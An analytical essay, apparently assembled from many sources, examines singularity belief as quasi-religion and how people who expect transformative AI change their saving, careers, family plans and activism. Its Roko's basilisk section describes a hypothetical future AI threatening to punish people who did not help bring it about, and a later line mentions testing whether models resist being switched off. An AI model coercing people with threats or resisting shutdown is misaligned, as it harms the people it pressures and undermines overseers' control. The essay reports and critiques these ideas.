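
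Moravec and Kurzweil expect a kind of resurrection, in which future minds simulate the dead closely enough to bring them back. Geraci doesn't judge whether any of this will happen. He thinks the religious content matters either way, because popular books influence which research people fund and how they talk about robots.

He also claims that these hopes result from Jewish and Christian ideas that pervade Western culture. He contrasts the West with Japan, where followers of Shinto can find spiritual power in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood.

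This is weak evidence, because Japan and America differ in much besides religion, and people who have never read Revelation also want to live longer and see their dead relatives again. The pattern also fits some authors better than others. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on souls or resurrection.

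The essayist Megan O'Gieblyn found a more recent religious ancestor in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was leading towards a final union of minds with God. According to Fisher and Severini, she shows that singularitarian ideas strongly resemble his. She also finds a possible direct link between the two. Kurzweil holds that a person is an enduring pattern rather than the matter that carries it, so a copy in a machine would still be the same person. O'Gieblyn places this view in a long tradition of speculation about what survives of the self.

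Kurzweil is open about the parallel with religion. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and he has described his work as a spiritual quest.

### Roko's basilisk

The most notorious example comes from LessWrong, whose users mostly look down on religion. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument based on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.

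In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets $10, and if neither does, each gets $1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. You get more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. You should therefore cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed a decision theory that gives this answer.

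Roko applied the idea to parties who live at different times. Suppose people can predict how a future AI will behave. A benevolent AI would want to exist as soon as possible, so that it could start helping. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing everybody who had known about the risks to humanity but had not given all their spare money to reduce them. People who foresaw the punishment would give the money before the AI existed. The AI would have most reason to threaten people who had thought about the argument, so reading it might put you in danger. The argument is therefore known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

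Roko presented the argument as a reason not to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, though many later accounts say he was trying to raise money for AI research.

Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* sets out the objections. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did, so it would only waste resources. The AI would do better if people believed its threat but it never carried it out. Nobody knows enough about a future AI to predict it in the detail the argument requires. And if you ignore all such threats, nobody has a reason to threaten you.

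Most users rejected the argument at the time, but Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had had terrible nightmares about it. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He later said he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but had worried that someone might find a version that worked. The ban backfired, because outsiders took it as proof that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk, and the users couldn't deny it on their own site.

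The anthropologist Beth Singler discusses the episode in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) as an example of *implicit religion*, a secular commitment that works like a religion for the people who hold it. She points to the anxiety on the forum, the way people treated the singularity as a being with intentions, and the argument's debt to older religious ones. The Last Word on Nothing compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because you lose little if you are wrong, while an unbeliever who is wrong goes to hell.

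Both arguments rely on the same arithmetic. If a threat has probability *p* and would do you harm of size *L*, it is worth making a sacrifice of size *c* to avoid it whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. With a large enough *L*, even a very improbable threat seems to justify any sacrifice. But a different god might punish you for worshipping the wrong one, just as a different AI might punish you for helping its rival, so you have no reason to obey either unless you can say which is more likely.

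Singler is right that the argument has a religious form. But the argument is weak evidence of a shared creed, because most of the community rejected it and its author opposed building the AI. The ban looks more religious, since churches have also forbidden texts they considered dangerous, but biologists withhold details of deadly viruses for similar reasons.

### Belief without proof

In 2012 the philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith, and called them *fideists*. Fideism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it.

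They compared the singularity with the miracles in Christian creeds because both are important, unseen and distant in time. They thought a reasonable person would believe in such an event only if there were a proof or good evidence, and they found neither. Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, isn't certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They concluded that believers have no adequate reason to expect the singularity, not that it won't happen.

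Vinge replied that pure deduction is little use outside mathematics. He said people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each, as he had tried to do by listing symptoms that would count against a singularity. He didn't mind some faith among entrepreneurs, since without it the world would have fewer failures but also fewer inventions. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov saw religious thinking on the other side of the argument, in the idea that brains do something no computer could ever do, which he considered a relic of the belief in an immaterial soul.

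Bringsjord's standard is too strict if it requires certainty. A future major earthquake in California is also important and unseen, and geologists can't prove when it will come, but nobody says they expect it on faith. His criticism does apply to anyone who calls the singularity inevitable, as Kurzweil does. The singularity was harder to imagine in 2012, before machines could write programs or prove difficult theorems on request.

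The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a similar objection in a recent video, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. She called claims that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argued that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine must carry out to build something smarter than us, because anyone who knew would already have done it.

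Häggström answers that Hattiangadi's argument would rule out forecasting any invention that doesn't yet exist. He is right, and the argument is especially weak when applied to AI. Engineers train language models without specifying the operations that the models will use, so they don't need to know those operations in advance. Hattiangadi therefore needs a different reason to reject the 2030 date, though Häggström's answer doesn't make that date likely.

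### A bundle with a name

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper criticising the whole tradition, which they call *TESCREAL*, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, and longtermists consider it a moral priority to improve the very distant future. Fisher and Severini summarise Gebru and Torres's charge as a political one, that optimism about technology owes less to science than to an ideology friendly to authoritarian rule and a new eugenics.

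The philosopher Torres once believed in the singularity. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres recalls reading Kurzweil in about 2006 and being frightened at first. Kurzweil's book later persuaded Torres that nothing could stop the technology, and about ten years after that Torres worked as a research assistant on the book's sequel. Torres now rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and is founding an institute to oppose the ideologies behind what Torres calls a "Digital God".

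The label has some historical basis, because many people moved from the Extropians' mailing list to LessWrong. Torres also quotes a *New York Times* profile in which Amodei tells a friend about *The Singularity Is Near* one night in 2007 and says the singularity could come in their lifetimes.

But the label groups people who want to build superintelligence with people who want to ban it. In *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine, the futurist David Wood calls it a "lazy concept" and compares it to ethnic stereotypes. Someone can also accept the whole critique and still expect powerful AI. Torres worries about an "out-of-control AI race", which would be less worrying if the technology didn't work.

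### Searching Reddit for gods

Most of these critics discuss authors, philosophers or executives. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious language among ordinary users of six Reddit forums: r/singularity, r/Futurology, r/Transhumanism, r/AskPhilosophy, r/ArtificialInteligence and r/Christianity. They call the treatment of AI models as oracles or semi-divine beings *GPTheology*.

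For each theme, they took the 30 top-ranked posts and up to ten comments on each, for a total of 2,051 texts after removing duplicates. A language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the religious or spiritual points from every text as short statements, 7,857 in all. A program then found the pairs of statements closest in meaning, and a language model replaced each pair with a summary. They repeated this until no remaining statements were similar enough to merge. This produced 29 trees, each with original statements at the bottom and a general theme at the top.

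Users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, consulted ChatGPT like an oracle, or feared the Antichrist. Some were obviously joking, such as one who said he was polite to chatbots so that they would spare him in the revolution. Chereș and colleagues conclude that the religious framing "arose organically" from the discussions.

The method can't support that conclusion. The researchers' search phrases included "AI god", "worship AI", "Church of AI" and "AI cult", so they were bound to find religious language. They then used the model to look for religious points in everything the search returned. Other phrases, such as "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", aren't religious in themselves, but the researchers classified them as prayer and ritual. Critics also use "AI cult" to mock believers.

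The study therefore can't show how common such language is. If a search finds 2,000 comments that mention gods, they could be 20% of a forum with 10,000 comments or 0.2% of a forum with a million. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a random sample of all comments.

A few people do worship AI, or have tried to. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a small, short-lived church meant to develop "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* counts the church and Roko as "literal" examples of religious belief in technology. The description fits the church but not Roko, who wanted to prevent his basilisk.

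### Six features of a millennial movement

The historian Frederic Baumgartner defines *millennialism* as belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society, after which everything will be different. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot 2026) applies this idea to AI. The definition is so broad that it covers nearly every adherent of the singularity, as well as anyone in 1800 who expected steam engines to transform society. The table compares hopeful and fearful adherents on six narrower features.

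| Feature | Hopeful adherents | Fearful adherents |
|---|---|---|
| The change is near | Yes | Yes |
| It changes everything | Yes | Yes |
| It brings salvation | Yes for Kurzweil, partly for people who hope for cures | Only if people manage to prevent a disaster |
| A chosen group benefits | Usually not | No, the danger is to everyone |
| Prophets announce it | Yes | Yes, but others dispute their forecasts in detail |
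| Events could prove it wrong | Yes for exact dates, hardly for vague ones | Yes for dates, less so for the danger itself |

The two groups differ most clearly on salvation. In Thelot's pattern, a corrupt world passes through a prophecy, a time of suffering and a threat to human survival. Then a higher power intervenes and paradise follows. Kurzweil's readers expect the paradise, while many fearful adherents expect the catastrophe with nothing after it. Thelot writes that in both Christian and AI stories the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise. That isn't true of the stories told by people who campaign for a pause, because they think governments can prevent the cataclysm and that nothing good would come of it.

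Thelot casts the researcher who makes superintelligence safe as the saviour. This role fits some companies better than it fits the campaigners. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology "prophets" of claiming that only they can protect humanity from what they build. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that after ChatGPT, rationalists stopped asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came and began asking what would happen *when* it did. He thinks this led them, too, to see themselves as potential saviours of humanity.

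Adherents rarely say that only some people will benefit. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 required a singularity for everybody. Thelot argues that in practice only rich people will be able to afford machine immortality. That is a serious worry about inequality, but it doesn't make the movement like one whose members believe God has chosen them.

The two groups also differ in how events could prove them wrong. If 2045 passes without a singularity, Kurzweil will have been wrong. A forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone is harder to test. The danger remains possible as long as nobody builds superintelligence, and if the forecast is right, nobody will survive to confirm it. Researchers can still test parts of the argument on today's models, for example by checking whether the models resist being switched off.

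Kurzweil's beliefs fit the pattern of a millennial movement well, except that they don't involve a supernatural power. A PauseAI volunteer's beliefs fit it badly, and the expectation that AI will automate most jobs by 2035 hardly fits it at all.

### From resemblance to falsehood

Thelot also states the inference that many critics only hint at. Because the warnings about AI have the same structure as older prophecies, the essay says, they are "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. The priest and journalist George Pitcher dismisses AI alarm in similar terms in Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, as a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. Written out in full, the argument is:

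1. Forecasts of the singularity resemble religious prophecies of the end.
2. Those prophecies came from human hopes and fears, and they have all failed.
3. So the singularity forecasts probably come from the same hopes and fears, and will fail too.

The part about hopes and fears commits the *genetic fallacy*, judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most of the doubters accepted the theory. Lemaître's faith and the theory's resemblance to scripture had no bearing on whether the radiation was there.

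Thelot's own example creates the same difficulty. To show how a secular story can follow the pattern, Thelot describes scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers really saw an asteroid approaching, their warning would fit the pattern very well and still be true.

The record of failed prophecies is a better argument because it is about whether such predictions come true. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates that people have predicted for the apocalypse. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, adds Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. If something has never happened in *n* trials, a standard rule estimates the chance that it will happen in the next one as 1/(*n* + 2). After 200 failures, this gives about 0.5% for the next prophecy.

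But such a list could never include a correct prediction, because if the world had ended, nobody would be left to compile it. The result also depends on which predictions you count. Wulfstan had no testable theory of how the world would end, whereas AI forecasters argue from measured trends and working machines. Earlier AI forecasts, some of which failed badly while others did well, are a more useful comparison than 200 dates drawn mostly from scripture.

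### What is left of the comparison

The resemblance to religion does give a reason to check for wishful thinking. A story that appeals to people's deepest hopes will win believers even if it is false, so the number of believers is weaker evidence that it is true.

Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and then learn that a group of clever people believes it. The table shows how much their belief should change your estimate. All the numbers are invented.

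| How appealing the story is | Chance they would believe it if true | Chance they would believe it if false | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not very | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Very | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| So appealing that truth makes no difference | 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, their belief isn't evidence either way, so your estimate stays at 10%. A critic who shows that people believe something for bad reasons has removed one argument for it, but hasn't given any reason to think it's false.

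Wishful thinking has clearly affected some forecasts. Kurzweil's failed prediction about life expectancy, for example, would have saved his life if it had come true. David Brin said he thought a singularity was likely because the alternative was too awful. But Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters pick dates for AI that fall just within their own lifetimes, and found little support for wishful thinking as a general explanation.

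It is harder to say what a fearful adherent wishes for. Nobody hopes to die, but Newport suspects that people can enjoy being right or feeling important. According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, has attributed his concern to being "mildly depressed". Geraci and Robinson report that Singler argues that both the hope and the despair grow out of anxiety. Sceptics have feelings about the subject too, since most people would like to believe that their jobs and children are safe. Motives alone can't refute a forecast, because they would then refute the sceptics' forecasts as well.

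Some adherents don't see the comparison to religion as an objection. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees that the singularity is not itself a religion but considers it compatible with religious views.

In his November 2026 essay, Williams shows how to doubt the forecast without diagnosing the people who make it. He divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims:

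- Within a few years, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI.
- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every intellectual task.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

He writes that it would be wrong to dismiss all this as the ramblings of charlatans, however nice that would be, because well-informed people hold these views and support them with plausible arguments. A responsible sceptic, in his sense, doesn't call today's models fancy autocomplete or assume that human abilities depend on some mystery no machine could reproduce.

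Williams begins his own case for doubt with what he calls default scepticism, the view that crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence. This keeps the sound part of the argument from failed prophecies, because changes on that scale are rare whether a prophet or an economist predicts them. Adherents could answer this objection with better evidence, whereas no evidence could stop their forecast from resembling the Book of Revelation. Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Sceptics therefore have to allow that the believers might be right, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily when societies decide what to do about AI.

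## How does the expectation change the way adherents live?

Adherents by definition let the forecast guide what they do, but hardly anyone has measured how. The best evidence on careers comes from a survey, and the best evidence on saving is mostly economic theory. Evidence on children, health and giving comes mainly from interviews and first-person accounts. Reporters look for people who have done something striking, so these accounts show what some adherents do but not how many do it.

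### Education and careers

In October 2026 three doctoral students at MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, and 9% more likely. About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenured job, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

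These mathematicians didn't need to believe in the singularity or belong to any community to rethink their careers. AI had begun to solve hard problems in their own field, and even a student who thinks machines will never surpass people at everything can doubt that universities will keep hiring as many mathematicians. But Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* notes that the respondents were volunteers. Unhappy people may have been keener to answer. The 70% also includes anyone whose chances fell at all, whether from 90% to 85% or from 90% to 10%.

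Adherents change careers because they expect powerful AI, and the change can take years. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* is a diary by tobyj, a member of London's effective altruism community. On a country walk in 2017, a DeepMind researcher told tobyj that machines would soon be able to do anything a human can, and tobyj didn't really believe it. A year later, tobyj found Bostrom's *Superintelligence* more unsettling, but a friend said experts expected powerful AI to be at least 40 years away. By Easter 2023, tobyj was reviewing career options with AI as a main worry, and that June tobyj ran an event for about 70 people on governing AI.

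The people building AI have little advice for the young. Qureshi introduces an interview with a writer who asks researchers at the leading companies, off the record, what an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades should do, and hardly any could say. In Rob Price's report for Business Insider, republished in Chinese as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026), a data scientist advises clever people to become cool and attractive instead.

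### Saving

Nate Soares, the president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, no longer saves for retirement. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. His 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, was opened at Google, which he left in 2014. People can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so the lack of contributions doesn't by itself show that he stopped saving. But he could have saved elsewhere, and he says he doesn't.

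Kokotajlo told Price that he has less money each year than the last. In 2022 an alignment researcher told tobyj that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Several readers of the diary replied that they still paid into theirs.

Elon Musk expects AI to create such abundance, with a high income for everyone, that retirement savings will be irrelevant, though Fortune (2026) reports that he also fears a crisis of meaning when jobs no longer matter. When Business Insider asked its newsletter readers about his idea, only 6% of the roughly 200 who replied were willing to rely on AI, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* The respondents were self-selected, and nothing suggests that many were adherents.

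Whether it makes sense to stop saving depends on the odds. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of an event that makes your savings worthless to you, because either you die or everybody becomes rich. Money set aside for 30 years then keeps 0.95^30, or about 21%, of its value to you. At 1% a year, it keeps about 74%.

| Chance of the event | Value kept after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
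|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% a year | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 50% every ten years | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Soares's odds are worse than those in the last row. A 25-year-old who accepted them would have good reason to save much less, while someone two years from retirement would have little reason to change anything.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a March 2025 post on the effective altruists' forum, suggests multiplying the amount you would otherwise save by the estimated chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before you retire. If the chance of it arriving is 5% a year and you retire in 30 years, you would save about a fifth of the usual amount.

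The rule cuts saving too much for people who would hate to be poor in old age. For someone who would normally save 15% of their income and will have nothing else to live on in retirement, it reduces saving to 3.2%. In a simple economic model with one period of work and one of retirement, the best figure is 3.6% if halving this person's spending would double the value of an extra dollar to them. If it would make an extra dollar four times as valuable, the best figure is 7.6%, about half the normal amount.

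All of this assumes that AI can only make savings less useful. If automation pushes wages down and most income goes to the owners of capital, savings could become more useful, because people without any would depend on the government or charity. Suppose one in four of the possible events has this effect, and that money is then worth five times as much to you as in an ordinary retirement. With a 5% risk of an event each year, a dollar saved for 30 years has a 21% chance of keeping its ordinary value and about a 20% chance of being worth five times that. On average it is worth about 1.2 ordinary dollars, which is a reason to save more than someone who doesn't expect AGI. If only one event in ten has this effect, the average is 0.6, which is a reason to save less.

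In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy of people who expect wealth to decide who gains from AI. They compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, even though their capital earns a lower ordinary return. This result depends on who will own the machines' output. If governments shared it equally, as a universal high income would require, most of the reason to compete would disappear.

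Forum users have taken up this argument. On 18 November, eight days after the AI Futures Project moved its dates to 2027, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two replies argued against stopping. One said that fear of a "permanent underclass" was a reason to avoid falling into it, not to cut savings. The other commenter, who was trying to be more careful with money, wrote that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

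### What interest rates imply

If most people expected their savings to lose their value, they would spend more and lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to test whether financial markets expect AGI soon. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version, they argue that both hopeful and fearful forecasts should raise *real* interest rates, which are rates after inflation. With a term for extinction, the usual textbook formula is roughly

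r = ρ + γg + h

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, and *g* is the expected yearly growth in their consumption. γ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a jump later, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%, because people want to spend while they can. If there is no extinction risk but growth is 20% a year, the rate is 21%, because people who expect to be rich soon see little reason to save now.

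Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their original post. They concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. Either way, the people who control most of the world's money weren't acting as if they expected it. The rates don't show how adherents behaved, because a few thousand LessWrong readers could not have moved them even by emptying their pensions.

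The January 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* objects that economic growth may bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2040, for example, has a reason to save for it, and such saving would hold interest rates down. The hopeful forecast could then be compatible with fairly low rates.

Another objection is that people who fear doom don't go on spending sprees, because their choices only matter if they survive. They plan for survival, like a losing card player who assumes the next card will be the one they need. But unlike the card player, who gives up nothing by assuming this, a saver gives up things they could enjoy now. The objection may describe how people behave, but it doesn't show that they should ignore the risk.

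In Maresca's model, people save more than usual, but interest rates still rise well before the technology arrives because people want to own capital themselves. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence against widespread expectations of AGI, whether those expectations would lead people to spend or to save. A rise would be harder to interpret because government borrowing can also push rates up.

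### Children and health

People who expect the singularity soon have less reason to avoid having children than to stop saving for retirement, unless they fear that the child will suffer. This is because parents and children can enjoy a childhood from the start, while a pension pays out only at retirement.

The evidence is mostly forum comments. In *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, one parent says they have no second child because their estimate for 2040 rose from 30% to over 70%, and their timelines have shortened since. They also think a second child would interfere with their work on reducing the danger. In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a commenter with four children says they wouldn't let AI deter them from having children.

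Asparouhova lists belief in AGI, climate activism and effective altruism as movements that discourage people from having children. The evidence is stronger for climate activism. In a survey of about 600 Americans aged 27 to 45, 96.5% worried about how their children would fare in a changed climate. But people can worry about this and still have children, and a few comments on LessWrong can't show whether adherents have fewer children than similar people elsewhere.

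Adherents have reason to take different health precautions depending on whether they are hopeful or fearful about the singularity. Kurzweil told his readers to stay alive until medicine could stop ageing. Max More signed up for cryonics, in which people who die too early are frozen in the hope that they can later be revived, but this would be useless if the machines killed everybody.

The Chinese article repeats a story that young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer within a few years. It names no smokers, so the story may be only a rumour. Smoking would still be harmful even if AI did cure cancer, because it also causes heart disease.

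Price describes fearful adherents who prepare for a pandemic that AI helps to create. A researcher at a small safety laboratory, whom Price calls Henry, planned a shelter in a tent made for growing plants. Fans would push air in through professional-grade filters to keep germs out. Henry expected to pay less than $10,000, including food for three years. He later decided to buy land in California for a more permanent shelter. An entrepreneur sells ready-made shelters for $39,000. A filter might well protect someone from a virus, but not from a hostile superintelligence. Wennerberg quotes a passage from the AI Futures Project in which drones kill the people who survived in bunkers.

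### Hope and dread

For someone who is seriously ill or stuck in poverty, the cures and abundance that members of r/accelerate look forward to may be the best reason to hope for a better life within ten years. Forum posts can't show how long that hope lasts, or whether anyone puts off ordinary treatment because of it.

Fearful adherents have left more detailed accounts. By February 2023, tobyj felt "a vague sense of impending doom most mornings" and would look out over the rooftops of East London and picture swarms of killer drones. In the diary, tobyj also names the dark winter, an anxious temperament, and a project running out of funding as possible causes. At tobyj's event in June, guests put notes on a wall chart to show when they expected AGI and how likely they thought it was to end in catastrophe. Most put the chance of catastrophe near 25% and AGI about 20 years away. A smaller group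 thought there was about a 75% chance that everyone would be killed in around seven years.

Loneliness can make the fear worse. In 2021 a doctoral student in machine learning told tobyj that he thought AI would kill him, and that he felt "a bit crazy" because nobody in his laboratory took the danger seriously. A year later he still thought AI would probably kill him, but he had left the doctorate and felt much better. His surroundings had probably contributed a good deal to his distress.

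People in these communities advise one another not to live in constant dread. One commenter, discussing whether to have a baby, says that being "very doomy" is unhealthy but admits that avoiding it is easier said than done. A reader of tobyj's diary recommends films about people who rediscover life after a terminal diagnosis, and thinks that love of life is a better motive for safety work than fear of death. Soares refers to a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis says that people should be playing tennis instead of cowering when the atomic bomb comes, but Soares would rather they were lobbying for treaties.

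Some of Price's interviewees take living for the present further, with wild parties or hard drugs. These choices can do lasting harm to anyone who lives another fifty years.

### Giving, resigning and protesting

Henry gives a third of his income to AI safety charities and has sworn off romance to devote himself to the work. He puts the chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years at about 50%. Giving now fits that forecast, because a donation in 2040 may come too late if the danger is that close.

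Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 over what he considered irresponsible AI development. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that the post had over 115 million views by the next day. The story reached the general public through reports such as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

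Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is much better evidence of sincerity than a worried statement from someone who keeps their job and shares. Critics often suspect that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, but Coxon gained nothing from a higher valuation of Anthropic, because he had worked there for four months and employees receive their shares only after six. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of recklessness too.

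The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, though he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic about two weeks before he explained why on 11 September. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many former colleagues are terrified but feel trapped in a race, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton was about to join METR, where he hoped to show that outsiders can check the companies' work.

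In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio appealed to those who had stayed. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) rejects the argument that one company or country must win because its rivals would be worse. Bengio admits that he once played down the danger himself so he could keep doing work he loved. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted the race and simply try to make their own work as safe as possible.

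Bengio concedes that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he runs to build safer AI. Whether a particular researcher should leave depends on what they could achieve outside and who would replace them. Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention, but a tenth would probably draw far less. Before Coxon quit, Soares advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead, but later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him.

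Far more people worry about AI than protest against it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts opinion polls with a march in London on 28 February 2026, which PauseAI called the largest protest ever organised specifically about AI safety. About 300 people took part. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% said that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

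SmarterArticles concludes that September's warnings changed beliefs but not behaviour. The evidence for this is weak, because the essay relies on a British march in February, which can't show how Americans reacted in September. The essay also points out that AI was not among the 16 national worries in a Gallup survey that March, but Gallup had not included AI in the list of issues it asked about. Some politicians were already acting, including Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who had announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned.

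### Why do people who expect catastrophe live normally?

Wennerberg writes that if he thought humanity had a 10–50% chance of going extinct next year, he would be out of his mind. He finds it strange that Hubinger can report such odds as calmly as if they were trivia. He suspects that safety researchers have trained themselves to suppress their fear, and that some of them secretly enjoy the idea of an apocalypse.

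But Hubinger's figure was a 10% chance over ten years, or about 1% a year. At that rate, money saved for 30 years keeps nearly three-quarters of its expected value, so someone with these odds still has reason to save, see the dentist and plan next summer's holiday. The forecast has a larger effect on the choice of work than on life outside it, because one person might slightly reduce a danger to billions of people. Benton says that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before anyone got rich from language models.

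Many decisions are also hedges, since preparing for extinction is mostly pointless and people usually need a plan in case they survive. For example, Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that the economist Anton Korinek and his wife, Sharon, took an extra, very expensive holiday and stopped saving for one large future expense, but didn't give up on the future altogether.

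In *bistrofan's Shortform*, a commenter suggests that people who expect AGI still worry about birth rates because they are holding out hope. In this view, deciding against children "amounts to betting on death". This is a plausible account of how people feel, but it would be hard to test, because hope and hedging can lead to the same decision.

Lack of influence matters more for the public. One more person on a march, or one fewer person using a chatbot, hardly changes what AI companies do. A person can therefore fear AI and still ask it to summarise a document without contradiction, as long as they don't think that giving it up would help. The 300 marchers accepted a small inconvenience for a small chance of influence, but most people with the same fears did not.

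Many people probably also hold the belief weakly. In a POLITICO poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September, 17% said that advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity someday. "Someday" could mean 2030 or 2300, and only a fairly early date gives anyone a reason to stop saving. Respondents also risk nothing by giving a pollster a frightening answer. They would reveal more about what they expect if they had to choose between a payment now and a larger one in 2040.

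The mathematicians show that even a belief based on direct experience can take time to change behaviour. According to Radar Digital, 81% of respondents had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so and 56% were undecided. A doctorate takes years, and leaving it has immediate drawbacks. Many adherents face a similar choice, but must make it before they can see whether the forecast is right.
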